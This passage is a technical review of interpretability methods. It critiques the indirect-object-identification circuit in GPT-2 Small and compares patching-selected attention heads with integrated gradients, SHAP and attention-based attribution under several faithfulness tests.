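| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Sends a similar signal by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | The final "to" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | The final "to" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
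| Backup name-mover | 8 | The final "to" | Takes over when name movers are missing |

With the other heads' outputs replaced by their averages, the circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's attention heads, counting each head separately at each token position.

### What the circuit adds to word scores

The circuit shows how the second "John" makes the model more likely to predict "Mary". Heads at that word pass a signal to the S-inhibition heads, which change the name movers' queries.

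Wang and colleagues also worked out what the signal contains. The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where it first occurred. To separate the two, they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name, the place or both had changed. The logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T.$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the signal marks John's place and −1 if it marks Mary's. $T$ is 1 if the signal carries John's name, −1 if it carries Mary's and 0 if it carries another name. Reversing only the place took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit. Reversing only the name took it from 3.55 to 1.77. The model therefore rules out John more by his place in the sentence than by his name. Word scores can't separate these signals, because both come from the same word.

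Knowing the operation also lets us predict errors. If the model rules out whatever name has occurred twice, a second "Mary" should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of adding these sentences without knowing the circuit. The circuit doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary".

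### What the 26 heads leave out

The circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference with every feed-forward network still running. Removing any one of these networks except the first did little damage, but when Wang and colleagues removed all the networks after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The feed-forward networks therefore do something essential that the circuit doesn't describe.

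Wang and colleagues also don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Some other ways of tracing circuits leave out even more, because they fix every attention weight at its value on the prompt. This makes the analysis easier, since each head then just adds up fixed multiples of its inputs. But the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where the name movers attend. If that attention were fixed, the analysis would miss the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, along with the effects of the heads that feed into them.

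A circuit can also match the model's output without containing everything the model uses. A simpler version with 13 of the 26 heads came within about 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both a circuit and the whole model and checked whether their outputs still agreed. When they chose the heads at random or by type, the full circuit stayed close to the model, while the simpler one did much worse. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the full circuit and the model. So the full circuit is still incomplete, but these sets mixed several types of head and showed little about what is missing.

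An average logit difference hardly reflects the model's mistakes either. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the IOI circuit explains them, using 60,000 prompts, of which the model gets only 640 wrong. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on about 99% of these prompts without explaining any of the errors.

### How much of the 87% depends on the test?

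Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in the same way. They then varied the test on the IOI circuit. The circuit recovered less of the logit difference when they replaced outside activations with values from a single contrasting sentence instead of an average over many. It also recovered less when they replaced those activations at every token position instead of sparing only the positions the circuit specifies.

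Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads, so the heads in the circuit could still communicate through connections it doesn't list. When Miller and colleagues let information flow only through the listed connections, the median recovery was well over 100%. This means that the missing parts were, on balance, suppressing the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a circuit is most of the mechanism.

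The result also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, or 89%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they computed the percentages first.

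Despite these results, the copying test and the experiments on the S-inhibition heads still support the circuit, since they don't depend on the 87%. But the results do mean that the 87% depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that they know completely because a compiler built it from a short program. The program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the network carries information about token positions. Setting it to zero breaks the program, so it seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing it with its value on another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both, so it seems not to belong. An earlier study graded three automatic search methods based on such replacements against the circuit defined by zeros, and all three looked imperfect. Miller and colleagues found that all three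 could be perfect when graded against the circuit defined by replacements.

Similarly, replacing a head's output with its average over IOI sentences keeps the information that a name comes next, while replacing it with zeros removes that information. Whether the circuit should include the heads that supply it depends on whether predicting that a name comes next counts as part of the task.

The direction of patching also affects how heads rank. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked heads once by corrupting them and once by restoring them. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 when the contrasting sentence only swapped the two names. With three unrelated names, as in the original search, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15.

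### One circuit for the task or one for each prompt?

A circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on a given sentence. Miller and colleagues found that recovery varied widely from prompt to prompt. A few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Recovery was consistently higher when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than when the names followed the order of the example sentence.

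*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that the model gets right. The circuits cluster by name order and template wording. Averaging over prompts therefore discards as noise some systematic differences in how the model solves the task.

Someone who wants to explain one answer, as word scores do, needs a circuit for that prompt. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for such circuits in ordinary multiple-choice questions as well as in IOI. They first had to replace the usual measure, the share of performance recovered. On one marketing question, the model favoured the right option by −0.04, by −0.16 when they corrupted the question, and the circuit favoured it by 0.10. The usual score comes to 2.15, as if the circuit had recovered 215% of the model's performance. Their measure is

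$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_M - L_C}{L_M - L_{M'}}\right|,\ 1\right),$$

where $L_M$ is the model's performance on the question, $L_C$ the circuit's, and $L_{M'}$ the model's on the corrupted question. It treats overshooting and undershooting alike and gives this circuit a zero.

On IOI, Wu and Barez limited each circuit to 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections, chosen with a gradient-based estimate of the effect of patching. A single circuit for the whole task recovered about 65% of the model's performance over the dataset, while circuits for individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average. They attribute the lower recovery on individual prompts to noise in the gradients, which averages out over many prompts, and to scoring connections one at a time, which ignores how they combine.

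Circuits found on paraphrases of a prompt sometimes worked better on that prompt than its own circuit did, so the method generates many candidates and keeps the best. With this method, 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a question from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that is about 5,000 connections, far too many for a person to read as a series of steps. Picking the best of many candidates on a single prompt also makes it easier to find one that matches by luck. And because the measure has a minimum of zero, a very bad circuit lowers the average no more than a useless one.

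### Would another search find the same circuit?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeats automatic circuit searches on resampled versions of the same data. It compares the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 when each new dataset was drawn at random, with repeats, from the original. At that average, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The circuits were notably less stable in larger models.

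Part of the variation in discovered circuits comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes CEAP, which finds circuits that are more stable when the data is resampled and match the model's behaviour about as well. The paper's experiments still handle each sentence template separately because different templates activate distinct circuits.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests 136 pairs of task versions, across four tasks and three models, and finds that a circuit from one version often fails on the other. The median overlap between the two circuits (Jaccard index) was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. This difference is small, so overlap is a poor guide to whether one circuit can replace another.

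Two searches can find different circuits without either being wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuits non-unique if two different ones both reproduce the model's performance within some tolerance. Adding one irrelevant connection to a circuit could satisfy that definition, so the more interesting case is two circuits that barely overlap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative sets of neurons are common when the model is unsure of its answer and rarer when it is confident. It also finds that setting neurons to zero leads to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

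Even a stable circuit may not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components are consistent from one example to the next, but that removing one task's circuit damages performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. The circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same feed-forward networks, which the IOI analysis left out. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task, but only a small fraction of the neurons recur across its examples.

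A circuit's algorithm may be more stable than the components that implement it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a study that followed circuits in the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components changed, but the algorithm stayed the same and tended to reappear in models of other sizes.

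## How can word scores and head circuits be put to the same test?

Researchers usually test word scores by removing words, and circuits by replacing the outputs of heads. The results can't be compared directly. If removing "Mary" lowers the logit difference by 4 and replacing the output of head L9H9 lowers it by 1, that doesn't make the word scores four times as good as the circuit, because the sentence has 14 tokens and the model has 144 heads, which all depend on those tokens. A fair comparison needs explanations that rank the same things.

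### Getting both into the same units

One solution is to turn heads into word scores through their attention weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method called AT2. The score of token $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i},$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the token while the model writes its response, and $\theta_h$ is a coefficient for how far to trust that head. To learn the coefficients, they take 2,000 training texts, hide a random half or so of the tokens 32 times in each, and fit the scores to the changes in the response's probability. This costs about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new text afterwards takes less time than a single forward pass.

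AT2 uses every head in the model. One could restrict it to the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but nine of them would have no effect on the scores. AT2 only counts attention from the positions where the model generates text, which in the example sentence is the final "to". The nine heads act at earlier words, and they include the ones that detect the repeated "John". A fixed coefficient also can't capture what a head passes on from a word, which may differ from one sentence to the next.

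The other solution is to apply integrated gradients and SHAP to heads. For SHAP, the heads become the players, and $v(S)$ is the logit difference when the heads in $S$ keep their outputs from the original sentence and the others take theirs from a contrasting one. With 144 heads there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, so one has to sample. Adding the heads one at a time in a hundred random orders takes 14,400 forward passes per sentence.

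For integrated gradients, the path runs from the heads' outputs on the contrasting sentence, $z'$, to their outputs on the original, $z$:

$$\text{IG}_h = (z_h - z'_h)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{z_h} f\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

Unlike words, heads feed into one another, which complicates adding up their scores. If $z$ covers the heads of one layer, their scores add up to the effect of switching that whole layer. But the S-inhibition heads work by changing what the name movers in later layers do, so both groups get credit for the same part of the logit difference, and a total over all the layers counts it twice. Shapley values avoid this because they divide one total among all 144 heads.

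*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking the top-scoring tokens in one experiment and the top-scoring components in another. These experiments compare the methods with each other on tokens and on components, but they don't compare word scores with a circuit.

### Tests that remove words

The most widely copied tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its prediction on text $x$, and $r$ for the words that an explanation picks out. Then

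$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words a model relied on should lower the model's confidence. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone should produce nearly the same probability as the full text. When a method scores words instead of picking them, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

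The three-word game from the section on SHAP shows how much comprehensiveness depends on the number of words removed. If we measure it with the logit difference instead of the probability, removing "Mary" lowers the output from 3 to −2, so comprehensiveness is 5. Removing the second "John" as well raises the output to −1, so comprehensiveness falls to 4. The larger explanation scores worse even though the extra word has a positive SHAP score.

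A result also means little without a random control. On FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against sources, DeYoung and colleagues found a comprehensiveness of 0.037 for attention weights and 0.034 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.122 for both. *Noiser* (2025) includes the control in its measure by reporting the logarithm of the ratio of a method's result to the random result, so a negative value means the method did worse than chance.

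These tests can compare methods on one model, but they are unsuitable for comparing models. Crothers and colleagues masked words in order of their integrated gradients until the prediction changed. On Wikipedia comments, their BERT and RoBERTa classifiers detected toxicity about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. Yet BERT's prediction never changed on 9% of samples, compared with 86% for RoBERTa. Most of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic, so RoBERTa's stability is arguably desirable.

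A developer can also game the tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector for missing words to the model, similar to the method Slack and colleagues used to fool SHAP. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of random word scores from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's task performance.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two other tests. The top-$k$ drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, for a whole response $Y$ to an input $X$:

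$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k \text{ words}).$$

A fall from 90% to 9% counts the same as a fall from 0.9% to 0.09%, even though the second hardly matters in practice. The test also ignores everything below the top $k$.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the words. One removes many random subsets, adds up the scores of the words that remain each time, and checks whether these totals put the altered texts in the same order as the actual probabilities do:

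$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(v^{(j)})\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_i^{(j)}\big\}\Big).$$

Here $v_i^{(j)}$ is 1 if word $i$ is present in the $j$th altered text and 0 if it isn't, $f$ is the probability of the response, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. In the three-word game, SHAP and leave-one-out rank the words in the same order, so they get the same comprehensiveness score. But SHAP's LDS over all eight subsets is 0.85, compared with 0.71 for leave-one-out.

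When each word has a 50% chance of removal, LDS mostly measures the model's behaviour on fragments, because nearly all the altered texts are missing about half their words. It is also biased towards scores whose sums predict the model's output, which gives AT2 an advantage because Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted its coefficients to the same kind of ablation.

### Tests that replace components

Circuit tests have a similar problem with size, because a larger circuit usually recovers more of the model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, therefore measure each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. At each size, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

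$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's value replaced. A circuit that does no better than $\varnothing$ gets 0, and one that matches the model gets 1. Two measures then combine the sizes, with $k$ as the share of connections in the circuit:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

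A method should have a high integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and an integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) of zero. Suppose its circuits recover 140% of the logit difference at half the sizes and 60% at the other half. Its CPR is 1, which looks like a perfect match, but its CMD is 0.4. Mueller and colleagues introduced both metrics because earlier studies had mixed up two aims. CPR suits a search for components that help with the task, while a method can also improve its CMD by finding components that hurt, such as the negative name movers.

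Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits. Sizes above 20% of the connections make up 80% of the range, while sizes of 1% or less, the only circuits a person could hope to read, make up about 1%. Suppose a method recovers nothing with up to half of the connections and everything with all of them. If a straight line joins those two points, its CMD is 0.75, with 0.5 from the lower half of the range and 0.25 from the upper half. Mueller and colleagues report the same value for random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 Small.

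Counting connections also puts circuits made of heads at a disadvantage. Including a head counts as including every connection that leaves it, so even a few heads make a large circuit by this measure. A simpler way to compare heads chosen by different methods is to take the same number from each method.

### What fills the gap?

All of these tests replace something, and the choice of replacement can change which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier by covering the pixels that each method scored highest. The covering was done in 11 ways, including black, blur-like local averages and several kinds of noise. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on which was used.

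They also prove that this happens in linear models, whose workings are fully known. Suppose a model outputs $x_1 + 3x_2$, with $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 1$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 3, so this test favours methods that rank $x_1$ first. Integrated gradients with a zero reference do this, with scores of 6 and 3. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to each input, noise in $x_2$ moves the output three times as far as noise in $x_1$, so the test favours the plain gradient, which gives scores of 1 and 3.

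The reverse test, which starts from a fully covered image and restores the highest-scoring pixels, gave a more stable ranking. But Picard and colleagues distrust it because about 80% of its result came from images unlike those the classifier had trained on. Among the standard ways to fill in covered pixels, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training images.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found a similar instability in a language model, Gemma-2b. Their own test masks the top-scoring 10% of the words in a text, and a second language model replaces them with other words to try to change the first model's answer. If the answer doesn't change, the test masks another 10%, up to half the text. A method does well if replacing few words changes the answer.

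To see how unnatural the altered texts were, they counted how many looked less probable to the model than 99% of the original sentences. These are the results for film reviews from SST-2, with the words chosen by Kernel SHAP:

| How the words were replaced | Gemma fine-tuned on the task | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by one of three editors | 0.7–0.9% | 1.7–6.4% |
| Deleted | 0.6% | 81.4% |
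| Hidden from the attention heads | 0% | 74.1% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" token | 1.3% | 99.8% |

All seven kinds of replacement ranked the attribution methods similarly on the fine-tuned model, but only the three editors agreed with one another on the instruction-tuned model. Their agreement is limited evidence, because all three learned the same task in the same way, and an editor may change an answer by exploiting a quirk of the model. The disagreement among the other replacements is still a problem, especially since most people now want to explain general-purpose models.

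Researchers haven't settled on a replacement since. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses padding tokens, *DMDIntel* (2026) uses spaces, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides words from the attention heads. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only under identical perturbations. Identical perturbations are necessary but not enough, because in the linear model the choice of replacement determines which method ranks first even when every method uses the same one. A comparison should use several replacements and report whether the ranking changes.

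Circuits have the same weakness, as Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit.

### Six heads in GPT-2 Small

Mahale adapted the *ERASER* tests to attention heads, which makes the study the closest thing to a common test for the example sentence. It used 50 IOI prompts, made from 25 pairs of names and two templates. In the contrasting prompts the names trade places, so the right answer becomes the wrong one, and the average logit difference goes from 3.36 to −3.53. Mahale patched each head's output from the original prompt into the contrasting one and measured how much of this gap it restored:

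$$\text{Effect}_h = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

The six heads with the largest effects made up the circuit: L9H9 (17.4%), L8H10 (12.3%), L7H3 (10.3%), L10H6 (8.9%), L9H6 (6.3%) and L10H0 (6.2%). They total 61.4%. Mahale labels L10H0 a backup name mover, although Wang and colleagues counted it among the three main name movers.

The two tests are

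$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\sum_{h} \text{Contrib}_h}{LD_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = 1 - \frac{LD_{\text{ablated}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The sum covers the six cited heads, and $LD_{\text{ablated}}$ is the logit difference with those heads removed. High values are good on both, so sufficiency runs in the opposite direction from the original. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Mahale ran the same tests on six heads ranked by attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, and on six random heads:

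| Six heads chosen by | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching effect (the circuit) | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Attention entropy | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Chance | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

The circuit's F1 is 75% higher than that of the attention-based heads, as Mahale emphasises, but only 0.4 points higher than that of random heads. The circuit also has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three. Removing its six heads lowers the logit difference to roughly 2.6, while removing six random heads lowers it to roughly 2.4. On the scale that *Noiser* uses, the circuit's comprehensiveness would be −0.27, which is worse than chance.

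The circuit's whole advantage therefore comes from its sufficiency score, which has several problems. The formula adds up the effects of patching one head at a time, rather than measuring what happens when the six heads are kept and the other 138 are replaced. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit the second way. Mahale also chose the six heads because they had the largest effects, so no other six could have had a larger sum.

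The arithmetic is also inconsistent. The effects are shares of the 6.89-logit gap between the original and contrasting prompts, so 61.4% is 4.23 logits. But the sufficiency formula divides by the original logit difference alone, which is 3.36, and that gives 126%. Mahale reports 100.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.0% over the 50 prompts. The most likely explanation is that the software capped every value at 100%, though Mahale doesn't mention a cap.

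Even without a cap, the sum would be hard to interpret because L8H10 and L7H3 are S-inhibition heads, whose effects overlap with those of name movers such as L9H9. For the same reason, the missing 38.6% may not belong to the other heads, although Mahale assumes it does.

The result for random heads is strange too. If the effects of all 144 heads did add up to the whole gap, six average heads would have a sufficiency of about 9%, far below the reported 46.7%. A single random set that happened to include a strong head could produce that figure. Mahale doesn't report the number of random sets or the spread of their results, so it is hard to tell how reliable the random heads' 6.8-point lead over the circuit on comprehensiveness is. The circuit's own average has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

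Attention entropy is a weak baseline for ranking heads, because a head that always attends to the previous word, or always to the first, has very low entropy whatever the sentence is about. Ranking heads by how much they attend to "Mary" would be much closer to what people mean by an attention-based explanation.

Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup mechanisms. The IOI circuit's backup name movers make this plausible, but it doesn't explain why random heads did more damage. Perhaps they included early heads that the model needs for almost any text. The replacement value may also matter, but Mahale doesn't specify it.

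Another of Mahale's results does not fit the backup explanation well. Head L10H10 appeared in 82% of the prompts on which comprehensiveness was low, so Mahale added it to the circuit, and F1 fell from 36.0% to 34.4%. If sufficiency stayed at 100%, comprehensiveness must have fallen to about 20.8%. If L10H10 had been compensating for the other heads, removing it along with them should have raised comprehensiveness.

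The study provides good evidence that each of the six heads can affect the answer on these prompts, but it doesn't show that the six together explain the answer better than a random set.

### A fairer experiment

Mahale's setup needs only modest changes to bring in integrated gradients and SHAP:

1. Write IOI prompts in many templates and in both name orders, and divide them into three groups. Use one to choose heads, one to settle details such as the number of steps, and one, with new names, for the final test.
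2. Score all 144 heads by activation patching, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values, using the same logit difference and the same contrasting prompts for each.
3. Take equal numbers of heads from each ranking, for example the top 3, 6, 13 and 26. Add the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues published.
4. On the final prompts, replace the outputs of the chosen heads and measure how far the logit difference falls. Then restore them, replace the outputs of all the other heads, and measure how much of it remains. Report every prompt, without a cap.
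5. Do the same with 1,000 random sets of each size, drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with different replacements, such as outputs from the contrasting prompt, averages over many prompts and zeros.

Holding back prompts for testing matters because Mahale seems to have chosen and tested the heads on the same 50 sentences, all of which name the indirect object first. Mueller and colleagues hold back a private test set in *MIB*, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Comparing the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers would show whether a method has found the right heads or only the right layers.

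The computation is manageable on a model as small as GPT-2. Patching takes 144 forward passes per prompt. Integrated gradients with 50 steps in each of the 12 layers take 600 forward and 600 backward passes. SHAP would take 14,400 forward passes per prompt, or 720,000 for 50 prompts.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) already includes one of these controls. It zeroes up to 800 heads in order of their SHAP values and compares the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random heads. Each condition covers 1,000 predictions that were originally correct and 1,000 that were wrong. But the SHAP values explain a separate classifier, which predicts from attention patterns whether the language model is right. As with the probes that Xie and Al-Moubayed used, a poor result could be due to the classifier. In the experiment proposed here, SHAP would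 explain the same logit difference that the test measures.

The result could still depend on whether heads are ranked by signed or absolute score. The negative name movers will probably get large negative scores, so a signed ranking would put them last and an absolute ranking would put them near the top. The signed ranking suits a search for heads that support "Mary", and the absolute ranking suits an attempt to reproduce the model's behaviour, so the experiment should report both. The result could also depend on choosing heads by their individual scores, because the six highest-scoring heads may not be the best set of six. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ranking heads by the effect of patching each one alone puts backup heads too low. Shapley values average over many combinations of missing heads, so they might rank backup heads more accurately, which the experiment can test.

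GPT-2 Small alone would be a poor basis for judging integrated gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) treats IOI in GPT-2 as a case where a single gradient already estimates the effect of patching accurately, so averaging gradients along a path could improve the estimate only slightly. The paper predicts large errors on the same task in Pythia-410M, so that would be a sensible second model to test.

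*MIB* makes part of this comparison. It uses integrated gradients to score both components and connections, with random circuits as a control, but it doesn't include SHAP, and it measures circuit size by counting connections instead of heads.

If integrated gradients or SHAP picked heads that did as well as the published ones, patching could no longer be called the better way to choose heads. The circuit would still include an account of what the heads do, such as L9H9 copying the name it attends to. None of these tests measures whether that account is right, because a bare list of the same 26 heads would get the same result.

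## Which finds the words a model relied on, gradients or selected attention heads?

In most published comparisons, attention heads selected by experiment have been better than gradients at finding the words a model relied on for its answer. But the two studies that describe their methods most fully compared the heads with a plain gradient. A plain gradient is computed only at the actual text, without the reference input and path that integrated gradients uses, so those results provide little evidence about integrated gradients.

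### One head that points to the source

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for a circuit in a more practical task than completing "John gave a drink to". In extractive question answering, the model gets a document and a question, and the answer is a phrase from the document. Because a model can often answer from what it learned in training instead, the researchers needed prompts where that answer would differ from the document's to find the heads that take the answer from the document.

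They took 1,000 factual questions, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write a passage for each, and then changed the answer in the passage. One passage puts the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle, so a model that answers "New York" has almost certainly read it there. Each prompt also has a corrupted version about something else, such as Big Sur in California. The search for the circuit then goes as follows:

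1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the intact prompt, replacing one head's output with the saved one. Hold all the other components at their original values, so that only the head's direct effect on the answer counts.
3. Score the head as 1 minus the probability that the model still gives its original answer.
4. Add heads to the circuit, starting with the highest score, until patching them all together brings the average score up to a chosen threshold.

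In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, about ten heads were enough for a score above 0.95, which means the original answer's average probability fell below 5%. When the model answered from memory, a relatively high score took more than 30 heads. The circuit for reading seems fairly robust. A search on only 200 questions found the same 14 heads in Llama-3-8B, in a slightly different order. Removing the circuit also lowered accuracy on three other question-answering datasets more than removing a random circuit did. Mahale's six heads in GPT-2 Small failed this control.

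A few heads in the circuit concentrate their attention on the answer in the passage. AttnAttrib, the attribution method that Basu and colleagues built on this finding, uses only the one with the lowest attention entropy, which in Vicuna is head 30 in layer 18. Choosing heads by low entropy worked poorly in Mahale's study, but Basu and colleagues apply it only to heads that patching has already selected, and they count only the attention on the passage.

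For each token of the answer, AttnAttrib finds the word in the document that this head attends to most and takes the sentence containing it. It then ranks these sentences by attention weight and returns the top few. The model already computes these weights while writing the answer, so the method needs no extra forward or backward passes.

Basu and colleagues compared AttnAttrib with four other methods. Two prompt the model to cite its source, either with the answer or afterwards. Another uses a separate model to find the sentence most similar to the answer. The fourth takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding and picks the text around the token with the largest gradient. AttnAttrib matched the labelled source better than all four on Natural Questions, on NQ-Swap and on HotpotQA questions that need little reasoning, where its F1 was about 20% higher. It did less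 well on questions that combine several facts, with F1 in Llama-3-8B falling from 0.59 on one-step questions to 0.43 on five-step questions.

The labels mark where the answer appears in the document, which may not be what the model relied on. If a model learned during training who wrote a book, a method that points to the right sentence gets a perfect score even if the model didn't use that sentence. Some of the test sets avoid most of this problem by replacing the real answer in the document with a different one, which the model is unlikely to give from memory.

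The chosen head attends to text that the model doesn't use. Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in some passages with a dash, so that the model had to answer from memory, and the head still attended strongly to the dash. Its attention marks where an answer ought to be, whether or not the model uses the text there. This can be useful, since putting the highlighted text back into the prompt raised accuracy by up to 9%, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the model had relied on. Integrated gradients have an advantage here because their axioms require a score of zero for any input that the output doesn't depend on.

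A second test, on long answers, comes closer to measuring reliance. Basu and colleagues removed the top sentences from the context $C$ to get a shortened context $C'$, and measured the change in the log-probability of the response $R$:

$$\left|\frac{\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C')}{\log p(R \mid C')}\right|.$$

On 1,000 examples each from CNN/DailyMail and a long-answer version of Natural Questions, AttnAttrib did consistently well compared with other methods. However, the score reflects how much the response's log-probability changes when a sentence is removed, regardless of direction. Removing a sentence scores 0.5 if the log-probability falls from −10 to −20, and 1 if it rises from −20 to −10. A method could therefore do well by finding sentences that had made the response less likely.

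It is also hard to tell how much the circuit contributes to AttnAttrib's success, because none of the four methods compared with it uses a head chosen without patching. One could choose such a head by trying every head on the 1,000 questions and keeping the one that finds the answer most often.

The method also might not work on answers that rephrase the document. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that attention weights are enough to identify heads that copy text word for word, but miss heads that transform the text they attend to. Such a head might attend to "born in Vienna" and promote "Austrian".

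### A coefficient for every head

AT2, a method by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry that uses attention heads to score words, draws on every head in the model instead of looking for a circuit. It learns a coefficient for each head because heads differ a lot in how useful they are, and averaging over all of them would obscure the useful ones. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about Neil Rackers' shortest field goal from a report of an American football game. Head 4 in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while two other heads attended to words that seemed irrelevant.

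Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets, one for news summarisation and three for different kinds of question answering. They also applied AT2 to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to find which parts of its written reasoning influenced its final response.

The gradient rival gives a piece of text $s$ the score

$$\sum_{i \in s} \big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \log p(Y \mid X) \big\rVert_1,$$

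which is the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes for the embeddings $e_i$ in $s$. Here $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the sentence of the response to explain. The score has no sign, so it can't separate words that support the response from words that count against it. It also shares the saturation problem of all plain gradients.

AT2 outperformed this baseline and average attention in all the settings, on both the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed badly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself. AT2 scores a new text in about an eighth of the time one backward pass takes, so any gradient method is slower.

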